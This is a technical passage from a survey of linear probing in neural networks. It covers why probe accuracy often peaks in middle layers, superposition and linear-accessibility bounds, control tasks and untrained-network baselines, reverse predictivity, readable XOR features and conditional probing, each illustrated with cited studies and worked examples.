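Training these networks directly encourages linear separability of the classes only at the last layer. Alain and Bengio regard any separability in earlier layers as a by-product, and they found its regularity surprising. But the probes predicted the same classes that the last layer was trained to separate, so accuracy would be expected to peak there. The comparison between blocks is also uneven because later probes had more inputs. The ResNet-50 probes used one pooled number per channel, and the number of channels grows from 256 in the first blocks to 2,048 in the last. Depth can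 help even without training, since layers with random weights lowered the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

### The peak in the middle

A property that the last layer doesn't need can become readable and then fade. In the XOR network, a linear probe can read *a* only at layer 1, because layer 2 uses it to compute the parity and does not store it. Language models might do something similar. Their last layer is trained to predict the next token, and the topic or sentiment of a whole text is useful only for making that prediction.

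Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which include classifying texts, clustering them and ranking them by relevance. The models included the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which doesn't use attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Clustering and ranking rely on distances between vectors, so these scores are a broader measure of how easily a layer can be read than a linear probe is.

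Skean and colleagues connect the peak to compression in the middle layers. They measured how widely a prompt's token vectors spread out, using the entropy of the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the vectors. Low entropy means most of the variation lies along a few directions. The entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, which predicts each token from the ones before it, but stays fairly high in BERT, which sees the whole text at once. The entropy measures geometry, so a drop doesn't mean the model has lost information about the prompt.

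Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast in vision. In four vision transformers that don't predict an image patch by patch, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose up to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts patches in sequence, accuracy peaked in the middle. They concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from the previous ones, causes the peak. BERT doesn't easily fit this explanation, because it is not autoregressive and they report that intermediate layers did better than the last layer in all the language architectures they tested.

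Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, propose a different cause. They point out that the vision models' pretraining data included ImageNet, so the earlier test used familiar images. They took a standard vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and probed it on 11 other datasets, including sketches, pet breeds and small photographs with added noise. The more the images seemed to differ from the pretraining data, the more accuracy fell in the last layers. After they finetuned the model on each dataset, accuracy was highest at the end of the network. They conclude that the last layers specialise in the pretraining data and that intermediate layers work better for unfamiliar images.

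Their evidence shows that a model can have a middle-layer peak without autoregressive training, but it is less conclusive about the cause. Finetuning makes the images familiar, but it also trains the last layer to separate the same classes that the probes predict, and either change could move the peak to the end. They also had no direct measure of how unfamiliar each dataset was, so they ranked the datasets by how well the finetuned models did on them.

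### Which part of a layer to probe

A transformer layer computes several vectors, and a probe can use any of them. In the study of 11 datasets, Odonnat and colleagues compared eight, including the usual choice, the residual stream at the end of the layer. On images with speckle noise, the best probe on the residual stream was 59.8% accurate, compared with 63.4% for one on the hidden units inside the MLP. There are four times as many hidden units as numbers in the residual stream, which may make it easier for a linear probe to separate the classes. On ordinary photographs of pets, however, the residual stream was better, with 89.2% accuracy compared with 83.5%.

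In a follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used more than 144,000 probes to test nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 text classification tasks, averaging vectors over all the tokens of a text. The best layers were between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. But moving the probe from the end of the residual stream to 60% depth changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Probing the normalised vector that enters the MLP at the same depth gave gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points.

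This normalisation step adds no information. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each number by a learned weight. It may help because the vectors are averaged afterwards, and rescaling stops a few very long ones from dominating the average. If so, part of the improvement comes from how researchers combine the vectors and has little to do with what the layer has computed.

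The same study covered 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. The best place to probe was most often the hidden units of the last layer's MLP, so the middle-layer peak is less general in vision than in language. Choosing the best place helped more on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. That correlation partly follows from how Odonnat and colleagues define difficulty, which is the error of the standard probe, because a dataset with little error leaves little room for improvement. In a more controlled test, they trained probes on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. The best depth moved earlier as the corruption grew. They describe their findings as observational and do not claim to have shown what causes the peak.

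Different properties are also most readable at different depths. In ELMo, a language model with two layers, Hewitt reports more usable information about parts of speech in the first layer than in the second, although the gap roughly halves when the measure excludes what the word alone reveals. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of language models in which sentiment was most readable in the middle layers, while information about times and places levelled off about halfway through.

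When a property becomes harder to read towards the end of a transformer, the information is probably still there, because Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity proof also applies to the last layer.

### When the code is not linear

A linear probe can fail even when the network represents the property in an orderly way. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones in its activations were only 62% to 75% accurate. When Neel Nanda and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to identify whether a stone belonged to the player about to move, it reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer.

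A stone's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is. Colour is therefore hard to read with a linear probe, for much the same reason that the parity of *a* and *b* is. Someone who had probed only for black and white might have concluded that the model doesn't keep track of the board.

Other codes are curved. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in several models doing addition. Suppose a layer stores the seven days as evenly spaced points on a circle. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, the best linear readout of the number explains only 66% of its variance, because day 6 lies next to day 0. A decoder that computes the angle recovers the number exactly. A linear classifier can also identify every day, since a straight line can separate any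 one point on the circle from the other six. Whether the layer passes a linear test would therefore depend on whether the researcher asks for a number or a category.

### When features share dimensions

A layer may also have too few dimensions to give every feature its own. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review its theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In the standard model, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so a readout of one feature also picks up some of the others, an effect called interference.

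Suppose a single number h = f1 − f2 stores two independent features, f1 and f2, which have equal variance and are usually zero and otherwise positive. The best linear readout of f1 is h/2 plus a constant, which explains half of its variance. The decoder max(0, h) returns f1 exactly unless both features are active at once. As the features become rarer, a smaller fraction of their activations overlap, so the share of variance this decoder explains approaches 1, while the best linear decoder still explains half.

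Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this into a general distinction between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly. Let z1 to zm be the values of m features, of which at most k are active for any input. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

Linear accessibility means every feature i also has a probe vector bi whose product with h is within a small error ε of zi, whichever k features are active. This condition is much more demanding than the first. In the table, O means a constant multiple of the expression is enough, and Ω means at least a constant multiple is necessary. The constants for linear decoders depend on ε.

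| Decoder and guarantee | Dimensions d |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoder, every combination of k features | O(k log(m/k)) is enough |
| Linear decoder, every combination of k features | O(k² log m) is enough; Ω((k² / log k) log(m/k)) is necessary |
| Linear decoder, one fixed combination, with high probability | O(k log m) is enough |

The nonlinear decoder in the first row searches for the set of feature values with the smallest total size that would produce h. This is a classical method from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals with few active parts from few measurements.

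The k² in the second row comes from the worst case, in which all the active features shift a readout in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, the overlap between a probe vector and each other feature's direction must stay below about ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlaps are around √(log m / d), so keeping them below ε/k takes about k² log m / ε² dimensions. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. With too few, at least one probe has sizeable overlaps with 2k other features. At least k of these shift the readout in the same direction, and an input that activates them makes the readout inaccurate.

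The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, since m appears only inside a logarithm. The required number of dimensions grows much faster with the number of features active at once. With ten times as many active features, a nonlinear decoder needs roughly ten times the dimensions, while a linear decoder needs closer to a hundred times.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't help much if the readout must work for every combination of features. This is consistent with the max(0, h) example, which allows rare failures when both features are active.

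Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxes the worst-case requirement and obtains the third row of the table. If the feature directions are random and independent of which features are active, interference from different features partly cancels out. The total then grows with √k instead of k, and without other noise a linear readout succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

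d ≥ (2k / ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

For 100,000 features with k = 20 active at once, an error tolerance of ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. The same kind of bound gives about 88,000 dimensions if every overlap must stay below ε/k.

Real networks may fall anywhere between these figures, because their feature directions aren't random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Their interference helps the readout in familiar contexts but can cause errors in unusual ones, such as a text about Christmas in July.

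A network may use features that a linear probe cannot read. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative nonlinear decoding, which recovers features from denser superposition than any linear readout can. A more powerful probe might read these features, but a sufficiently powerful one can also compute the property on its own, just as it could compute the parity from the four input bits of the XOR network.

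## Whether the probe or the network did the work

Restricting a probe to a weighted sum stops it from computing a complicated property on its own, but the probe's success doesn't prove that the network worked the property out. A linear probe can memorise labels, and an untrained network can make a property linearly readable. A researcher has to rule out both explanations before crediting the network.

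### Random labels

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task keeps the sentences, activations and probe of the real experiment but replaces the labels with random ones.

Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech. For the control, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Cabinet" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, because they are random, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising its tag. This also works on test sentences, as long as their words occurred in the probe's training data.

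The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes both label 97% of words with the correct part of speech, but one gets 92% of the random tags right and the other gets 70%, their selectivities are 5 and 27 percentage points. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the first probe could have reached most of its 97% accuracy by memorising a list of words and their tags. The second had less capacity to memorise.

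Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, the two-layer language model. Probes with hidden layers, which were popular at the time, had low selectivity. Linear probes were almost as accurate on the real task and much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did little to make the larger probes more selective, although other restrictions helped. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech, but probes on the second were considerably more selective. One likely reason is that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict any label attached to words, real or random.

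Control tasks gave researchers a reason to prefer linear probes, but these tasks only detect probes that memorise the word at the position they read. A probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural can't succeed that way, so it needs a different control. Control tasks also use the same trained network as the real task, so they can't show whether the network's training made any difference.

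### What an untrained network makes readable

Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights made handwritten digits easier to classify. The XOR network's input can illustrate the general reason. If we replace the trained layers with 16 numbers, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the four bits plus a random constant, the new layer's values on the 16 possible inputs form a 16-by-16 table. When the random weights come from a continuous distribution, this table is invertible with probability one, so a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of the 16 inputs exactly.

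No linear probe could read the parity from the input, but one can now read it perfectly, along with all the rest of the 65,536 possible labellings, nearly all of which are meaningless. A control task would expose this, since the probe would score as well on random labels as on real ones.

Realistic inputs are too numerous to list, and then the property has to be reasonably smooth. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a proof based on classical work on random features. Let ψ(x; ω) be a feature of the input x with random parameters ω, such as the cosine above. Suppose the property z can be written as an average over all possible features, each with its own coefficient β(ω):

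z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)·ψ(x; ω)

A network with d random features holds a sample of d of them. A linear probe can give feature i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, so that its output is the average of β(ωᵢ)·ψ(x; ωᵢ) over the sample. This works for the same reason that a random sample of voters predicts an election. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. To read k properties with a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

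d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

For one property with K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this gives 800 features. A property that changes abruptly with the input has a larger R, and doubling R quadruples the required width. The theorem guarantees that good probe weights exist, but finding them may take many examples.

### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew everything about the data. Two hidden values, each between −1 and 1, define a point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosines scrambles the point, and a network with two layers of adjustable width receives only the cosines. Some networks kept their random initial weights. Others learned to output the two values through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, which penalises large weights.

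By a width of about 100, a linear probe on the untrained network reached an R² near 1, as good as on a trained one. The researchers call this usual score the forward R². They then reversed the direction of prediction, much as *Beyond Decodability* does, and tried to reconstruct the activations f from the properties z:

R²_rev = 1 − (average squared error of the best linear prediction of f from z) / (total variance of f)

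Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear function of the two values predicts a network's activations. At width 1,024, both trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000. In reverse, the network trained with weight decay scored 0.9935 and the one trained without it scored 0.7841, while the untrained network levelled off at about 0.2. Nearly all the variation in the activations of the network with weight decay was a linear function of the two values. The values were equally readable from the untrained network but accounted for a small part of the variation in its activations.

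Weight decay probably matters because the readout needs large weights to pick up a faint signal, so penalising those weights favours networks that store the two values strongly. In the network with weight decay, 99.57% of the variance lay along two directions, compared with about 25% in the untrained network.

A low reverse score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible. In a layer of 768 numbers with equal variance, where 12 store 12 properties exactly and the others vary independently, the forward R² is 1 but the reverse R² is only 12/768, or 0.016. No other 12 properties could score higher, because the variance is spread evenly over 768 directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare the reverse score with a ceiling, the share of variance along the leading principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), using as many components as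 there are independent properties. The trained network without weight decay had a ceiling of about 0.80, so its score of 0.78 was close to the maximum.

Spectral concentration is one of two other tests that accompany reverse predictivity. It takes the same leading components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the fraction of each that is linear in the properties. This measures how well the properties account for the layer's main directions, counting each direction equally. In the simulation, it clearly separated trained from untrained networks at small and moderate widths, but at width 1,024 the untrained network scored 0.71.

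The last test is transfer, in which the researchers train a probe on images in one style and test it on images in another. If the probe depends on patterns specific to the first style, it should fail on the second.

### Six pretrained vision models

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the probes had to predict the 12 position coordinates of these six figures. The six models were all vision transformers. DINOv2 and three sizes of DINOv3 were trained on unlabelled images, DeiT on labelled images, and CLIP on images with captions. Each cell of the table gives the result for the pretrained model, followed by the result for an untrained copy of the same architecture.

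| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
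| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Untrained networks achieved roughly half to four fifths of the pretrained models' forward R², so much of a probe's score did not depend on training the network. The reverse scores of pretrained and untrained networks differed more, by a factor of at least seven in every model. Even so, the positions accounted for at most 38% of the variance they could have. In larger DINOv3 models, the positions are easier to read but account for a smaller share of the variance, perhaps because larger models represent more things as well.

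Transfer gave weaker evidence that the network did the work. The untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the pretrained one. The table also reports correlations, which ignore errors of scale. When the researchers rescaled the transferred predictions for DINOv3 base using half of the images in the new style, the R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, but the untrained copies did far worse, at 0.01 and 0.02.

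The forward comparison depends heavily on how strongly the probes' ridge regression penalises large weights. With the same fixed penalty for both networks, untrained DINOv3 base scored 0.33. It scored 0.66 when the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network, by testing several on held-out parts of the training data. Using the fixed penalty would therefore have doubled the apparent benefit of training. The untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones, so a probe needed larger weights to read them, which the fixed penalty discouraged.

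In a control with no network, a linear probe on the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32 predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than any of the six models. The pixels also had a reverse R² of 0.166 and reached 42% of their ceiling, a higher share than any model in the table. Each figure moves within its own fixed lane, which probably makes its position easy to read from the image. The positions were therefore already readable from the pixels, and the pretrained models preserved them better than the untrained networks did, in a form that partly carries over between styles.

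The evidence that the network's training matters is stronger for photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. Probes on pretrained DINOv3 and CLIP had a forward R² of about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for untrained copies. The attributes reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling with the pretrained networks and 7% to 11% with the untrained copies.

On simpler images, the untrained network can even score higher than the pretrained one on reverse predictivity. With dSprites, a set of plain white shapes on black, pretrained DINOv3 base had a forward R² of 0.42 and the untrained copy 0.16, but their reverse scores were 0.09 and 0.61. Position and size account for much of the variation in such pictures, so a network that changes its input very little can score well without having learned anything. Changing how the properties were expressed as numbers also reversed which network scored higher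 for two of six combinations of model and dataset.

Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a property encoded faithfully along a curve also gets a low score. If a layer stores only the seven days, as points on a circle, the day's number explains just 33% of the variance in their coordinates, while the sine and cosine of the day's angle explain all of it. A network may also use a property that scores low because it is stored faintly or in superposition. The tests measure how much of a layer's variation a property accounts for, not whether the network computed the property.

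### The XOR of unrelated features

The layers of a large language model may make many properties readable for no obvious purpose. In 2024 the researcher Sam Marks tried to disprove a colleague's claim that if a language model linearly represents two features, it will often linearly represent their XOR as well. The claim held in every case he checked.

Marks used 1,500 true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran them through LLaMA-2-13B and took the residual stream at layer 14 on the final full stop. He trained linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

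One probe had to detect whether a text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This combination has no obvious use in predicting text, yet probes for such XORs had perfect or near-perfect accuracy. When Marks split the statements into negated and plain ones and subtracted each group's average activation, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but probes could still detect its XOR with "Alice" and its XOR with the statement's truth.

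The result may not hold for every model and pair of features. In an informal attempt to repeat it with another model, using the sentiment of product reviews, probes reached more than 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. If the four combinations of two features sit at the corners of a square, a line that separates one corner from the other three also gets 75%, so a probe can reach that score even if the network has no direction for the XOR.

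If XOR directions are common, they threaten the assumption that a probe trained in one setting will work in another. Call the two features F and G, and let each be +1 when true and −1 when false. Let X be +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. Suppose the activations contain all three along perpendicular directions u, v and w, each of length 1:

h = α·F·u + β·G·v + γ·X·w

A researcher wants a probe for F but happens to collect only data in which G is false. In that data, X and F are always equal. With similar noise in every direction, the probe learns the direction αu + γw, which mixes the two. On the training data its output is

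(α² + γ²)·F

When G is true, X has the opposite sign from F, and the same probe gives

(α² − γ²)·F

If the XOR is as strong as F, the probe's output is zero and it does no better than chance. If F is three times as strong as the XOR, the output shrinks by only a fifth and the probe still works. A probe for true statements could therefore fail on other topics because every training example was about geography, even though geography had no correlation with truth.

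Real probes generalise better than the equal-strength case predicts. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" ones, although transfer from plain to negated statements was poorer. The XORs also seem to be weaker than the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components of the activations, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth component onwards.

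### Useful computation or accident

The model might compute XORs because they help. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so the XOR of "not" with the truth of the plain version gives the truth of the negated one. More generally, a single extra direction for the XOR makes every yes-or-no function of two features linearly readable. If F and G are 0 or 1, for instance,

F AND G = (F + G − (F XOR G)) / 2

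This doesn't explain why a model would combine "Alice" with "not". It may compute many combinations before it's clear which ones will be useful, but it can't compute all of them. Ten features have 1,013 XORs of two or more, and the number roughly doubles with each added feature. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making every XOR of N independent features linearly separable takes about 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features.

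The alternative is that XORs appear by accident. The model may compute F slightly differently when G is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to detect the combination. Marks tested a simpler version of this idea, that random processing alone produces the XORs, by shuffling LLaMA's weights and repeating the experiment. He concluded that random processing was not the explanation. But a shuffled network might fail to bring the two features together at the final full stop, which would prevent any XOR from forming there. He thought the most likely explanation was a mix of use and accident, in which the model computes many useful features that are slightly correlated with "F and G", and a probe can add up those weak signals.

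A small trained network supports the accidental view and suggests why probes still work. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. Only three inputs were on at a time, and the network had 1,000 hidden units for 4,950 pairs. Each unit gave every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern, so every unit contributed to every answer instead of computing only particular pairs.

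For any two inputs, the units fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, B only on the first, C only on the second and D on neither. With a constant of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, the activation function max(0, x) gives these values:

| First input | Second input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
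| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any function of the two inputs. The network learned AND, which is 4(A − B − C + D), but a probe can read the XOR from the same units:

first input = 4A + (8/3)B − 4C − (8/3)D

XOR = (20/3)B + (20/3)C − (40/3)D

The XOR needs larger weights than the first input, with squares that add up to about 267 compared with 46. Most probes are trained with a penalty on squared weights, so they favour the plain feature over the XOR.

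In the situation that Marks worried about, a probe for the first input is trained only on cases where the second is off. With the same numbers, and each class treated as a single unit, the smallest weights that fit these cases are 10/3 for A and B and −10/3 for C and D. When the second input is on, this probe gives 0 if the first is off and 0.83 if the first is on. A threshold of one half therefore classifies both cases correctly, even though neither was in the training data.

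Newgas notes that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights can reverse the preference in some cases. The network is far simpler than a language model, and its inputs don't share dimensions. But when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readouts appeared. So when sparse features are spread over enough random units, their XORs can be read with some error, whether or not the network has learned to compute them. The error grows quickly with the number of features combined, which would explain why a network doesn't contain exponentially many readable XORs.

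### When the architecture favours a linear code

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) see more significance in linear readability, arguing in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's design requires it. The copying step in attention and the final conversion into word scores are both linear, so a feature that passes through either step has to lie in the same subspace in every context for the step to pick it out.

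To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. In one run the model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the numbers formed a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear probe can therefore score poorly even when the network has done nearly all the computation, if the next component can read a nonlinear code.

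The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that if a linear step can already decode a feature, that feature has a linear form. It doesn't show that the network's own linear steps read every feature a probe can read, so it can't be used to distinguish a useful XOR from an accidental one.

Saurez and colleagues also describe a test that needs no trained probe. They use the activations for a word such as "France" as a direction and check whether the activations for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" point the same way. In LLaMA3-8B, the average activations for such phrases were closer to those for the matching word than to those for the other words in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. Because no weights are fitted, a probe's memorisation can't explain this result. However, the test compares averages, and the similarity may partly reflect words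 that tend to occur together in ordinary text.

### Controls for a probing study

No single control is enough, because a probe score can be misleading for several unrelated reasons. A study with every control below would still need interventions to show that the network uses the property.

| Control | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on random labels | Crediting the layer with what the probe memorised |
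| Probe the raw input or the token embeddings | Crediting the network with a property that was already easy to read |
| Probe several untrained copies of the network | Crediting training with what a wide random network provides |
| Choose the probe's penalty separately for each network | Mistaking weak activations for missing information |
| Test where an unrelated feature takes a value absent from training | Mistaking a mixture of the property and its XORs for the property alone |
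| Report reverse predictivity alongside its ceiling | Assuming that a readable property dominates the layer |
| Try a curved encoding of the property, such as an angle | Dismissing a property because its code isn't a straight line |
| Probe for combinations the network has no reason to compute | Treating readability as evidence of purpose |

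## Reading a concept apart from the local features beneath it

To show that a layer makes a concept readable, a researcher has to separate the concept from the local features that usually go with it. For example, the noun nearest to a verb is usually its subject, so a probe that only detects whether the nearest noun is plural would look like a good probe for the number of the subject. It would fail on "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. Comparisons with random labels or untrained networks might not reveal the mistake, since training can make the number of the nearest noun easier to read too.

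### Two senses of "without"

Saying that a layer holds a concept without its local features can mean that the network has computed the concept and discarded the features. For example, layer 1 of the XOR network stores a and b, which determine the parity, but it has no information about x1 alone, because x2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

A connection that copied x1 into layer 1 would change this. The layer would then store a, b and x1, giving it one bit of information about x1 while still determining the parity. It would also determine x2, which equals a XOR x1, although a linear probe couldn't read x2. A transformer's residual stream works much like such a connection. Local features become harder to read in it, but Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that they rarely disappear in the strict sense.

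Whether a feature disappears also depends on the inputs. If x2 is 1 only 10% of the time, a equals x1 in 90% of cases, and layer 1 has 0.53 bits of information about x1, even though the wiring hasn't changed.

"Without" can also mean that the concept is still readable after removing everything the local features predict about it. A layer can pass this test even if it discards nothing. For example, "record" can be a noun or a verb, so a layer that stores the word and also marks its part of speech in a given sentence contains information that the word alone does not.

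### Four possible outcomes

In the XOR network, *a* (whether x1 and x2 differ) can stand for the concept and x1 for the local feature. Linear probes on this network can illustrate every outcome a researcher needs to tell apart.

| Outcome | Where it occurs | Probe for a | Probe for x1 | Probe for a where a and x1 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are readable | Layer 1 with the extra connection | Works | Works | Works |
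| Only the concept is readable | Layer 1 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Only the local feature is readable | Input | Fails | Works | Fails |
| A surface cue passes for the concept | Input, if x2 is 0 in all the training data | Seems to work | Works | Wrong every time |

In the last row, a and x1 are equal throughout the training data, so the probe learns to output x1. It is perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind, but when x2 is 1, a is the opposite of x1 and the probe gets every case wrong.

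A high score on the concept therefore fits three of the four outcomes. Also probing for the local feature separates the first two, but ruling out the last requires examples in which the cue and the concept disagree. Real probes may also fall between these cases, because a probe can give weight to both the concept and the cue.

### Conditional probing

If researchers can list the local features in advance, they can measure what a layer adds to them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information for this purpose. Let B be a baseline that contains the local features, such as the embedding of a single word. The usable information that the activations Z add is

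I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains with the best decoder in the family V given only the baseline. The second is the uncertainty that remains with the best decoder given both the baseline and the activations. In practice, researchers train two probes of the same size, one on B followed by Z and the other on B followed by zeros.

Probing the representation Z and the baseline B separately and subtracting the scores can give a misleading measure of what Z adds. Hewitt shows this with a sentence in which "record" occurs both as a noun and as a verb. A probe on the words alone gives both occurrences the more common part-of-speech tag and gets 75% of the sentence right. A second probe uses a hypothetical representation that marks only the words whose tag is not their most common one and stores zeros for all the others. This probe gets 25%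 right, so subtraction gives −50 percentage points and the representation looks useless. But a probe given both the words and the representation gets everything right, a gain of 25 points over the words alone, because the representation contains exactly the information that requires context.

Activations can have a positive conditional score even when they don't predict the property by themselves. Suppose the baseline is a noisy reading of the property, y + n, and the activations contain only the noise n. The activations alone are useless for predicting y, but a linear probe given both can subtract n and recover y exactly. The ordinary score is therefore worth reporting next to the conditional one.

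### Parts of speech beyond the word itself

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to English text, using linear probes and each word's context-free embedding as the baseline. In ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information that the word's embedding already supplied. The gap also narrowed for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, where subtraction gave 0.99 and 0.81 bits and conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87.

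The scores for named entities and sentiment barely changed. In theory the conditional score can't be lower than the simple difference, because the probe can ignore the baseline. But the score for sentiment in ELMo's first layer fell from 0.18 to 0.17, which gives some idea of the measurement error.

The contrast was clearer in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 12 layers. Simple subtraction showed information about parts of speech declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information missing from the word's embedding persisted much deeper into the network, while the information the embedding already provided declined. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had placed parts of speech too early in the network because they did not separate the two kinds of information.

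### What each layer adds to the one before

Conditional probing against the embedding measures everything a network has made readable up to a given layer. It doesn't identify the layer that made the difference. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore used the previous layer as the baseline:

gain of layer i = accuracy(layers i and i − 1 together) − accuracy(layer i − 1)

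They then divided each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains, so that a layer's share could be compared across tasks. They tested seven BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish, using small probes with 64 hidden units.

In one pair of tasks, the probe had to tag the part of speech of words used in their most common role and of words used in a less common one, such as a word that is normally a noun used as a verb. In the other pair, which concerned sentence structure, the probe had to find the word that a given word depends on (its parent) or the parent's parent (its grandparent). The table gives averages over the seven models.

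| Task | Layer with the best accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less common part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy usually peaked in the middle of the network, but most of the improvement happened in the first three layers. Less common parts of speech, which depend more on context, had their largest gain earlier than common ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected the opposite, and suspect that the features most helpful to these probes are fairly shallow.

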